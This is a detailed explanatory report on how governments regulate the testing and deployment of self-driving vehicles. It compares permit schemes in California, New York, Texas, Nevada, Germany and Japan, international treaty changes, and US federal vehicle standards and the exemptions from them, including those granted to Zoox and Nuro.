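# Rules for testing and deploying self-driving vehicles: limits on place, time and manner, public funding of pilots, and the division of authority among agencies

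## How a self-driving test becomes legal

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that uses hardware and software to drive itself for all or part of a journey. Companies develop these vehicles in simulation and on closed tracks, then on public roads, where other road users have not agreed to take part in a trial. Governments therefore set conditions on where, when and how a company may test, and decide whose permission it needs. Some also pay for trials.

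The conditions vary widely, even within one country. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten American jurisdictions. Georgia and North Carolina require only that vehicles be registered, insured and compliant with existing federal and state law. California issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, for testing without one and for operation after testing. Understanding these differences requires some vocabulary, most of which lawmakers borrowed from engineers.

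### What the machine does and what people still do

Engineers call the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". It covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of it. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform this whole task for sustained periods within stated limits. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS, because it acts only for a moment.

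*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the standard scale for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while a human driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, and only systems at these levels count as automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system still needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself when something fails or conditions move outside its limits. A Level 5 system can do the same, with no limits on the conditions it can drive in. Most of the law on driverless testing concerns Level 4, the lowest level at which the driver's seat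 can be empty.

The levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on one street and Level 4 on the next. They also describe the role that designers intended for the human, regardless of what the human does. SAE International explains that someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a negligent one.

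The International Transport Forum's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015) quoted the SAE committee's description of its levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", but legislators used them in law anyway. California's permit rules apply to vehicles designed to reach Levels 3 to 5, which gives a company a reason to describe a higher-level vehicle as Level 2. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) anticipated this in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules it adopted in 2026, which let officials classify a vehicle using any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage.

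A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive, including roads, speeds, weather and hours. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives two examples: a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. An ODD starts as an engineering choice, but regulators can make it binding. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the companion rules for operation after testing, require a manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. A government can also impose its own limits, which apply even in conditions the software can handle. California bars heavy driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between depots or other non-residential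 sites.

When a Level 4 vehicle cannot or should not continue, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The definition does not require the vehicle to leave the traffic lane, so a car can stop safely for its passengers and still block a fire engine. The California DMV has a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for when a driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot resume, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it away. A company that applies to deploy a Level 4 vehicle must report every such stop from the previous 12 months.

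In much testing, a safety driver still sits in the driver's seat, supervises the system and takes over when needed. In California this person must work for the manufacturer or act on its behalf, complete its training programme and have held a licence for three years. A drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years disqualifies a candidate, as does fault for a crash that injured someone. The rules treat the car as an autonomous test vehicle even when a safety driver is on board.

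When a vehicle has no safety driver, people usually still assist or control it remotely, in one of two roles that the law distinguishes. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, for example by confirming that it may pass a row of cones, while the ADS keeps driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. California requires every remote driver to hold a DMV permit and meet much the same driving-record standards as a safety driver.

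### Why ordinary law gets in the way

Traffic law developed on the assumption that a person is driving. Codes require the driver to stop at a red light, carry a licence and help after a crash, and police give the driver the ticket. When nobody is in the driver's seat, legislators have to assign each of these duties to someone else. For traffic offences in California, a police officer issues a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

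Two treaties also rest on the assumption that a person drives the vehicle. Article 8 of the Geneva *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949) provides that every vehicle "shall have a driver". The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) has a similar requirement for moving vehicles and defines a driver as any person who drives. A test with a safety driver is fairly easy to reconcile with these rules, because a person is in the seat and ready to act, but a test with an empty driver's seat is much harder to reconcile.

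Governments loosened the Vienna text in two steps. An amendment that took effect in 2016 let the vehicle take over driving tasks if its technology conformed to United Nations vehicle regulations, or if the driver could override it or switch it off, according to *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*, an article from CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers. The amendment still required a driver. Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland then proposed a new Article 34 bis, citing legal certainty, in a paper that the United Nations (2020) circulated. Article 34 bis entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

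Article 34 bis treats the driver requirement as met while a vehicle is using an ADS that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument on vehicles, and domestic legislation on operation. The article has effect only in the territory where those domestic rules apply. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) contains the full text. The British government laid this paper before Parliament with a note that the United Kingdom had not accepted the proposal.

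So the amendment removes an obstacle but does not itself authorize driverless operation. A country with no legislation on driverless operation gains nothing from the amendment until it passes some, and a vehicle that may lawfully drive itself in one country gains no right to do so in another. The amendment also changes only the 1968 treaty. Negotiators are still working on the subject, and a UN *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) on automated vehicles in traffic had a session scheduled for December 2025.

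Vehicle standards also pose a difficulty because regulators wrote them for cars with steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, and a purpose-built driverless vehicle may have none of these. How serious the problem is depends partly on how a country checks vehicles.

In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards through defect investigations, mandatory crash reports and recalls. Ahsan and colleagues point out that the standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A company can therefore certify a robotaxi's equipment, such as its brake hoses and lamps, but no federal standard tests how well its software drives.

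Under type approval, an authority must approve the design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply a given UN Regulation accept one another's approvals under it. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS) (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system and show that the ADS performs at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without driver controls.

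UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists the new rules as two instruments, a UN Regulation under the 1958 agreement and a Global Technical Regulation. Countries can write the Global Technical Regulation into either a self-certification or a type-approval system, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page from the vehicle-security vendor AUTOCRYPT. The UN Regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries six months to object. Adoption fails if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News was therefore wrong about the UN Regulation when it expected the new rules to take effect in about a month.

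### One car and its permissions

Suppose a company fits an automated driving system (ADS) to an ordinary electric car and hopes to sell rides in San Francisco. California's rules are among the most detailed anywhere, so each kind of permission is easy to see.

The first set of rules covers the vehicle. The car left its factory certified to federal standards, and the company will eventually have to certify that its additions have not disabled anything those standards require. If it later removes the steering wheel and pedals, it must show that the car still complies or have an exemption, which is federal permission to use a vehicle that does not meet a stated requirement.

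The company then gives the DMV each test car's identification number, licence plate and software version. It must also prove that it could pay $5 million in damages, through an insurance policy, a surety bond or self-insurance.

Getting permission to use the road takes the longest. Before the car enters public traffic, the company must test it under controlled conditions that imitate each intended ODD as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that the car is safe there. The company then applies for a permit to test with safety drivers. The permit lasts two years, and a $3,600 fee covers up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers. The application must describe the company's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. DMV officials review it and may consult outside experts. Testing with no one in the driver's seat requires a different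 permit.

After testing, a company needs a third permit to deploy its vehicles. A driverless passenger car must first cover at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode under the driverless testing permit, throughout the operational design domain in which it will operate. For heavy trucks, the DMV set the minimum at 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without, part of which may take place outside California. The company must also send local authorities written notice of the roads, days and hours of operation, but the rules do not require their consent for the permit.

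Even then, the company needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger services, to carry paying passengers. Under the California DMV's rules, a testing or deployment permit does not replace any other licence. The April 2026 overhaul did not change the commission's requirements, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington.

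The distinction between testing and deployment is more legal than technical. In California, testing means operation by the manufacturer's own people to assess, demonstrate and validate the system, while deployment means operation on public roads outside a DMV testing programme. The same car with the same software on the same street could count as either. The clearest practical difference is that a company may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them or accept payment from anyone else for the ride. Ahsan and colleagues describe a single state authorization for driverless operation in Texas, with no series of testing stages. Counts of "tests" in one jurisdiction and "deployments" in another may therefore cover the same activity.

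### Three disputed assumptions

In 2018 the accounting firm KPMG published an index of countries' readiness for self-driving vehicles. The firm scored countries higher if they had fewer restrictions on testing, more government-funded pilots and a single agency in charge. All three criteria are open to challenge, though they sound reasonable.

Limits on place, time and manner may help or hinder. The 50,000 miles California requires take a company time and money, but they also produce a record that officials can examine before anyone buys a ride. A pilot programme is a trial of limited length or size from which government or industry intends to learn. It can run smoothly and still leave behind no service, usable data or better rule, so the number of funded pilots is weak evidence that public funding achieved anything. NHTSA regulates the San Francisco car's construction, the DMV its use of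 the road and the utilities commission its fares. A single agency might do all this faster and with fewer gaps, but it might also miss a danger that a second regulator, with different expertise and its own power to refuse permission, would have caught.

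## What the rules say about where, when and how tests may happen

KPMG's index rewarded countries for having fewer restrictions on testing, which assumes that restrictions can be counted. Legal texts are good evidence of what a company may not do, but the number of clauses is a misleading measure of how strict they are. New York rules out driverless testing with a single requirement, a licensed driver behind the wheel, while California's testing rules run to about 60 pages and allow it. It is more useful to ask whether each clause limits the place, time or manner of a test, or the number of vehicles.

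### Four kinds of limit

Rules on place can specify roads, set a zone or exclude a type of road. When New York first allowed testing in 2017, applicants had to give the origin, the destination, the sequence of roads and the distance to within a tenth of a mile, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Striking a Balance* (2017). Nevada's robotaxi approvals of August 2026 cover one county. California restricts driverless heavy trucks to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. Staff may not rely on an ordinary mapping app alone to reroute these trucks, because such apps do not show which roads the trucks may use.

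For passenger cars, California lets the manufacturer choose where to test. The company's operational design domain (ODD) may include geofences, which are digital boundaries around the area where the car may drive itself. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the full text of the 2026 testing rules, the department may suspend a driverless testing permit if the cars operate outside the stated domain. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can also close an area temporarily by sending an emergency geofencing message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

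Limits on time work much the same way. New York's 2017 application required the date and time of each test. California has no curfew, but the days and hours a company proposes for driverless testing become terms of its permit. To change them, for example to add night testing, the company must first complete at least 25,000 autonomous miles with safety drivers throughout the ODD and then file a modification application.

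Permission can also expire, and the time limits vary by state. In California, a driverless testing permit lasts two years, and an approved modification restarts that period. Texas sets no renewal date, but a company must update its file within 30 days of a material change, according to Ahsan and colleagues. In Nevada, a robotaxi company must begin service within 120 days of receiving its permit.

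Rules on how self-driving vehicles may operate cover the most topics, and the most important is usually whether a human must sit in the driver's seat. The District of Columbia requires a human safety driver behind the wheel of every self-driving vehicle. California allows an empty driver's seat at the later permit stages but regulates other aspects of operation. A company testing driverless vehicles needs new approval to raise their maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. An applicant for deployment must list the conditions its cars cannot handle reliably, and the California DMV gives snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones as examples. Some kinds of haulage are banned altogether, including bulk liquids in tankers and household moves.

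Rules on the manner of testing also cover dealings with the police, and these differ more than any others. New York at first required a police escort for every test, at the tester's expense. Arizona requires a written plan that explains how officers should deal with the vehicle. Washington State requires notice to local police within 14 days of operation. Wyoming only encourages operators to notify the highway patrol in advance.

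Few rules limit the number of vehicles. Nevada's approvals cap the size of each company's fleet for the first year. California has no standing cap, and its fees do little to limit fleet size, since each additional batch of up to ten vehicles after the first ten costs $50. But since April 2026, the department has been able to order a company to shrink its fleet in a particular area.

### California's three permits

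California's legislature passed its first self-driving law in 2012. The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and for driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The revision of 28 April 2026 was the largest since then, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Unlike the 2018 rules, the new ones require companies to move through the permits in order, with a fixed mileage at each step.

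| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Safety driver | May be empty | May be empty |
| Public-road miles first, cars and other light vehicles | None | 50,000 with a safety driver | A further 50,000 without one |
| Public-road miles first, heavy trucks | None | 500,000 with a safety driver, at least 100,000 of them in California | A further 500,000 without one, at least 100,000 of them in California |
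| Public-road miles first, vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph | None | 10,000 with a safety driver | A further 10,000 without one |
| Members of the public | Free rides only | Free rides only | Paid rides, if the utilities commission also agrees |
| Written notice to local authorities | None | Roads, start date, days, hours and number of vehicles | Roads, start date, days and hours |
| Application fee | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,275 |

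A company must drive 100,000 autonomous miles before it can sell rides in a driverless car, and a trucking company needs a million. These miles must come from "throughout" the operational design domain (ODD), so a company cannot drive them all on one easy road.

At the first stage, the state relies on the safety driver. The company must give drivers practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and its instruction must match each driver's experience to the maturity of the software. Only people the company has identified to the DMV may operate the car.

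The second stage replaces the driver with equipment, procedures and remote staff. The company must certify that its system meets the description of Level 4 or 5 and that the car keeps a communication link to remote staff over a network with a backup. From July 2026, it must also run an emergency telephone line that staff answer within 30 seconds. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, according to the California State Assembly paper. The company must publish a plan that tells police and fire crews how to approach the car, disable it, move it and get passengers out. At least ten business days before testing, it must tell local emergency agencies where to find the plan. The driverless permit also depends on the company keeping its permit for testing with a driver.

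The third stage lifts the ban on fares. A Level 3 car qualifies for it with miles driven under the permit for testing with a driver, while a Level 4 car needs driverless miles.

The revision also replaced companies' annual reports of "disengagements", the best-known statistic about Californian testing. Disengagements were occasions when the system failed or when safety required the test driver to take control. Companies now report monthly on miles travelled, system failures that made a test driver take over, immobilizations in a live traffic lane, and hard braking. These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect. Deployed vehicles are exempt only from the braking reports.

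Some of the new definitions leave gaps. A reportable system failure is a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, so a driver's takeover out of caution may no longer appear in the data if the company recognizes no malfunction. Hard braking counts only if it cuts speed by at least three metres per second, at more than five metres per second squared for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more, so a violent stop on a 25-mile-per-hour residential street generates no braking report. The immobilization report is more thorough, recording how long the car stood, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it stopped on rail tracks and whether other cars from the same company stalled within 50 metres.

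Before April 2026 the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It can now also reduce the company's fleet, permitted area or hours of operation, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department's announcement, also lists speed and weather limits. The department normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit, but it acts immediately against an imminent hazard. The company can demand a hearing, and it can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show it has fixed the problem.

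Teamsters California, a union body, sued the department over the rules in August 2026, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026), an article in the *Arizona Capitol Times*.

### New York, Texas and Nevada

Until 2017, New York law required every driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. A provision in the state budget then suspended that rule for approved tests but required a police escort. The Eno Center for Transportation estimated what the escort would have cost Waymo if California had copied the requirement. Waymo drove 635,868 autonomous miles in California in 2016, and New York charged $92.73 an hour plus 53.5 cents a mile for supervision. Assuming half the miles were on freeways at 55 miles per hour and half on city streets at 25, Eno put the cost at about $2.06 million, or a little over $3 a mile. City driving made up roughly two-thirds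 of the total because slower miles take more police time. The charge per mile was therefore highest on the dense streets where robotaxi companies most want to test. Eno thought a company as rich as Waymo could afford the cost but a start-up would struggle.

As of December 2025, New York still allowed only testing. J. J. Keller's *Autonomous Vehicles New York* (2025), a summary for companies subject to the rules, lists a licensed driver behind the wheel, $5 million of insurance and an application to the state as requirements. It does not make clear whether the escort is still required in its original form, and cost estimates from 2017 cannot be assumed to reflect what a test costs now.

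Governor Kathy Hochul proposed loosening the rules to allow a limited for-hire service outside New York City for companies that could show local support and meet safety standards, according to Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead*. She then withdrew the proposal. Newsday reported that Waymo was disappointed and that it could keep testing its eight cars in New York City, without passengers, until 31 March 2026.

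The testing provisions need periodic renewal. A budget bill for 2026–27 includes an extension, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 10008*. In May 2026 a state senator introduced a separate bill, *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would add a title on fully autonomous vehicles to the traffic code. That bill also has an expiry date.

Texas requires companies to get authorization from its Department of Motor Vehicles before operating vehicles on public roads without a driver. Ahsan and colleagues say the requirement took effect on 1 September 2025 and link it to growing deployment and emerging safety concerns. Companies must submit safety documents, proof of insurance, information for emergency crews and confirmation that the vehicle meets federal standards. The vehicle must also carry a recording device.

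The authorization sets almost no limits on place or time. Texas defines no ODD and sets no minimum mileage. State law bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles, so they cannot add such limits themselves. The department can add reporting duties as conditions of an authorization. It can suspend or revoke an authorization if the company fails to update its information, ignores the department's questions or endangers the public, but it must first give the company notice and a chance to correct the problem.

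Nevada's approvals are for paid rides, so they count as deployment, though their limits resemble those of a trial. On 20 August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates passenger transport in the state, unanimously approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari Services. The approvals cover Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. For the first 12 months Tesla may run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

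The approved area includes Harry Reid International Airport, but none of the three companies may serve it without permission from the county's aviation department. A company also needs the authority's consent to change its geofence or other operating terms. After the August vote, each company must still wait for its permit, which the authority issues only after its staff have verified that the company meets the conditions, including vehicle inspections, insurance and filed fares. The 12-month cap runs from the date the permit is issued.

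The three states limit different things. New York regulates who sits in the car, Nevada limits the operating area and the fleet size, and Texas mostly requires paperwork. Anyone who gives each state a single score for "restrictions" would have to decide how to weigh a fleet cap against a mandatory driver, and no legal text can settle that.

### Approved areas in Germany, permitted services in Japan

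Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow regular operation without a driver, and based the scheme on approved operating areas. An operating area is a specific set of public roads, whereas an operational design domain (ODD) is a set of conditions, such as "urban streets below 50 kilometres per hour, in dry weather", that could apply anywhere in the country. The Federal Motor Transport Authority decides whether the vehicle meets the technical requirements and grants it an operating permit. An authority under the law of the relevant federal state then decides whether the vehicle may use the roads its keeper proposes. The vehicle also needs ordinary registration.

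Each vehicle in regular operation must have a technical supervisor, a person usually based in a control centre who can switch the vehicle off and approve a manoeuvre when the system cannot decide alone. The supervisor does not steer the vehicle and does not have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle loses its connection, it must bring itself to a safe state.

A different section of the same act covers tests of unfinished systems. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues a testing permit, the company may use the vehicle only for testing, and someone must monitor it throughout. For a vehicle with an autonomous driving function, that person must be a technical supervisor on site. The supervisor may move to a control centre once the vehicle has its operating permit. California, by contrast, allows companies to test with no one in the driver's seat.

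Japan's scheme took effect on 1 April 2023 through amendments to its Road Traffic Act. To run a Level 4 vehicle without a driver, an operator needs permission from the prefectural public safety commission, the civilian board that oversees the local police. The operator submits a plan listing the vehicle, route, dates, hours and staff, and must appoint a supervisor, who can ride along or watch remotely. The commission checks that the plan stays within the driving conditions that the transport ministry approved for that vehicle.

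Japanese law also restricts the purpose of the journey. The service must carry people or goods and must benefit local residents, and the commission consults the mayor about that benefit. A car that drives around at night to collect data would probably not qualify. A company that is still collecting data and wants to test with a remote operator applies to the police for a road-use permit instead. The first Level 4 permission, in May 2023, went to a service in the small town of Eiheiji, where carts run at up to 12 kilometres per hour along about two kilometres of a former railway line. Ahsan and colleagues describe the Japanese approach as cautious and individual, and question how well it will scale.

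Britain, Singapore and China have permission schemes of their own, which differ mainly in how they divide the work among public bodies.

### Three tiers for ten jurisdictions

Ahsan and colleagues, transport engineers at North Carolina State University, have made the most systematic recent comparison of American rules, to show North Carolina its options. They chose nine states and the District of Columbia to cover the range from almost no regulation to formal permits, and answered the same 13 questions about each. These include whether permission depends on an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, as well as which body grants permission, what evidence it needs and when permission can end. The researchers drew their answers from statutes, regulations, guidance, official websites, and interviews in January and February 2026.

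Three tiers emerged, and each generally includes the one below:

- Baseline compliance requires that the vehicle meet federal standards and state law, with registration and insurance. Georgia and North Carolina stop here.
- Administrative self-certification adds a plan for dealing with police, a declaration through an official channel and reports after operation begins. Arizona and Washington use this model.
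- Permit-based authorization adds a decision by a public authority before the vehicle operates. The authors put California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia in this group.

Michigan and Wyoming do not fit these tiers. Michigan has no permit system, but manufacturers need state recognition before they test, which puts it between the lower two tiers. Wyoming does not regulate testing at all.

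The tiers describe how permission works and how much work it creates for the agency, which the authors rate as light, moderate or high. They are a poor guide to how much a company may do. The top tier includes both Texas, which authorizes driverless cars with few conditions, and the District of Columbia, which requires a driver in every self-driving car. The authors acknowledge this and also place the jurisdictions on a chart with two axes, one for how elaborate the rules are and one for how strict. They chose the positions by judgement, without a scoring formula that another team could apply.

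Some of the classifications are debatable. The paper puts Pennsylvania in the permit group, but its detailed table describes the state's model as "self-certification with elaborate guidelines". The California entry predates the April 2026 revision and still lists annual disengagement reports.

A simpler measure is whether a state allows full deployment. In April 2026, 26 states did, according to a map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026). Unlike the three tiers, this measure separates states that allow deployment from states that allow only testing, but it puts Texas and California in the same category.

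### One night test under four laws

Suppose a company wants to test ten Level 4 cars on city streets between midnight and 5 a.m. The cars meet national equipment standards, and their software is still in development. They carry no passengers, and nobody sits in the driver's seat.

California allows the test, but only after long preparation. The company must first drive 50,000 autonomous miles with safety drivers throughout its operational design domain (ODD), which has to include those streets at night. It must also give the city written notice of the streets, days, hours and number of cars, though the city cannot veto the test. The company then applies for a driverless testing permit, submitting a copy of that notice, its safety case, its crash and hard-braking reports from the past year and its plan for emergency crews. If the company later wants to start at ten in the evening, it must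 file a modification application.

Texas would require a company to get an authorization but otherwise leave it largely free. The rules that Ahsan and colleagues summarize do not vary by time of day or type of road. The company decides where and when its cars can drive safely, and cities may not impose a curfew on them.

New York would refuse because its terms, as of December 2025, require a licensed driver behind the wheel of each car, and a remote technician does not count. The company could run the same routes with drivers on board, but that would be a different test, because a driver can step in when the system makes a mistake, and an empty car has no such backup. Under the 2017 charges, police supervision for a five-hour night covering 100 miles would also have cost about $517 for each escorted car.

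In Germany, the company needs a testing permit and a technical supervisor on site because the software is still in development. The driver's seat may be empty as long as the supervisor is there. If the same system later received an operating permit, the supervisor could work from a control centre, and the cars could use only the streets in the operating area approved by the state authority.

So the same test is lawful in California after 50,000 miles, in Texas after an authorization and in Germany with a person nearby, but unlawful in New York. None of these provisions bans night driving as such, and the time limits companies face come mostly from individual permits. In San Francisco, for instance, regulators at first limited paid driverless rides to certain hours and speeds.

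### Where the wording leaves the decision to officials

The 60-page rulebook leaves the hardest questions to the officials who apply it. California's DMV may refuse a permit if it finds that the operation poses "an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules do not quantify that risk or specify what share of the 50,000 miles must be driven at night or in rain. An official who reads "throughout" strictly could require months of further driving, while another might accept a few hours in each condition.

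It is also hard to tell from the text how long an applicant will wait. The department has ten business days to tell an applicant whether its documents are complete, but the rules set no deadline for the substantive review that follows. A company could wait a year longer in one state than in another with identical wording.

Some clauses need an official's interpretation to make sense. The California DMV draft of January 2026 requires 25,000 miles of test driving before a company submits a modification application. Read literally, this applies even to small changes, such as adding a vehicle or removing a remote assistant, because they use the same form. The department presumably does not intend this, since a definition in the draft ties the form to seven larger changes, such as new areas, hours or road types.

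Agencies may also leave their powers unused. The California State Assembly paper counted only two DMV actions against manufacturers from the start of testing to June 2026. The department can now cut a company's fleet or hours, whereas before it could only suspend or do nothing. It might therefore intervene more often, or it might use the milder measures in place of suspension. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule, but the Assembly paper found no penalty for receiving one and no clear account of what the department would do with it. The paper also gave January 2026 as the starting date for these notices, but the regulation gives 1 July.

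Permit counts have the same limitation. In June 2026, 36 companies had permission to test in California with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received a driverless testing permit. The rules explain what the other thirty or so would have to do to get one, but neither the rules nor the counts show whether officials turned any of them away, whether the mileage requirement deterred them, or whether they never intended to test without a driver.

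## Vehicle design standards and exemptions from them

Separate national rules govern how manufacturers build vehicles, so a company can hold every state road permit and still be unable to operate its vehicle legally. Texas, for example, sets almost no limits on where or when a driverless car may go, but requires the company to confirm that the car meets federal standards.

Most robotaxi companies avoid needing an exemption from the design standards by adapting ordinary cars. Waymo's current fleet still has steering wheels and pedals, so it does not need the kind of federal approval that Zoox had to get, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Amazon's Zoox designed its robotaxi from scratch, without a steering wheel or pedals. Carrier Management (2026) describes an electric carriage that can reach 75 miles per hour, in which passengers sit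 in two rows facing each other.

### What a car without controls lacks

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover the equipment and crash performance of new vehicles. A manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle or put it into interstate commerce if it fails any applicable standard. In August 2025 Zoox asked for a temporary exemption from parts of eight standards, all of which contain provisions that make sense only if a person is driving. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* lists the eight standards.

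| Standard | Subject | A provision written for a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting | Keeps the driver's view clear |
| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Keeps the driver's view clear |
| 108 | Lamps | Switches for headlamp beams and turn signals |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Mirrors and a rear-view display |
| 135 | Brakes | A foot pedal |
| 201 | Impact with the interior | Sun visors |
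| 205 | Window glass | Clear glass wherever the driver must see out |
| 208 | Crash protection | Airbag warning labels, normally on the sun visors |

The brake standard is the simplest case. Zoox's car has brakes but no pedal, because the company never intended a person to drive it. Other designs can fail Standard 102, which requires a display showing the current gear. A car without a driver's side cannot meet Standard 110, which requires a tyre-pressure placard on that side.

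In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified its vehicle to every applicable standard, which made it "an outlier in the industry", according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the record that closed the agency's investigation. NHTSA demanded the company's reasoning that September, opened a formal inquiry in March 2023 and later inspected two vehicles. Its inspection report of December 2024 listed "multiple apparent noncompliances". Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a car with no driver needs hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

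The inquiry covered 64 vehicles and ended in August 2025 without a ruling on whether they were legal, because Zoox had by then applied for and received an exemption. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, Zoox could run some of them on public roads during its three-year disagreement with the regulator.

### Three routes round the standards

Congress created the first route in 2015. A manufacturer may put non-compliant vehicles on public roads solely to test or evaluate them, provided it agrees not to sell them afterwards. It needs no exemption, and there is no limit on the number of vehicles. But the allowance covers only companies that had sold certified vehicles in the United States before the law passed, such as General Motors and Ford, so it excludes start-ups that have never sold a car.

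Companies outside that group can use the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, under which NHTSA may exempt vehicles for research, demonstrations, training, display and a few other purposes. The agency decides by letter after an exchange with the applicant, without a public comment period. Until April 2025 the agency accepted only imported vehicles because its regulations dealt only with imports, so companies could not use the program for prototypes built in the United States.

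From 2016 to 2025 the programme exempted more than 460 imported vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The projects averaged little more than one vehicle each, so most were small trials.

Commercial service requires a different permission, under Part 555 of the federal transport regulations. The applicant must establish at least one of four grounds, which NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out:

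- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. Only companies that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year may use this ground.
- The exemption would help to develop or evaluate a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard demands.
- The exemption would help to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
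- Compliance would prevent the company from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as a compliant one.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest, and it must invite public comment before it decides. An exemption for hardship lasts up to three years. Exemptions on the other three grounds last up to two years and cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year. These periods limit how long a manufacturer may build exempt vehicles, but the exemption's conditions apply to each vehicle for its whole life. A manufacturer that applies for renewal at least 60 days before the period ends may keep building them until NHTSA decides on the application. The agency can end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that was based on false information, and any interested person may petition it to do so.

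### From Nuro to Zoox

NHTSA granted its first Part 555 exemption for a self-driving vehicle in February 2020, to the delivery company Nuro. Nuro's R2 carried only goods, at up to 25 miles per hour. In the United States, such slow vehicles fall under a short standard, No. 500, and Nuro needed relief from only three of its requirements, on mirrors, the windscreen and the reversing camera. Nuro applied under the provision for low-emission vehicles. NHTSA allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years and required reports on how they operated. The decision took more than 15 months, although the R2 had no occupants who could be injured in a crash.

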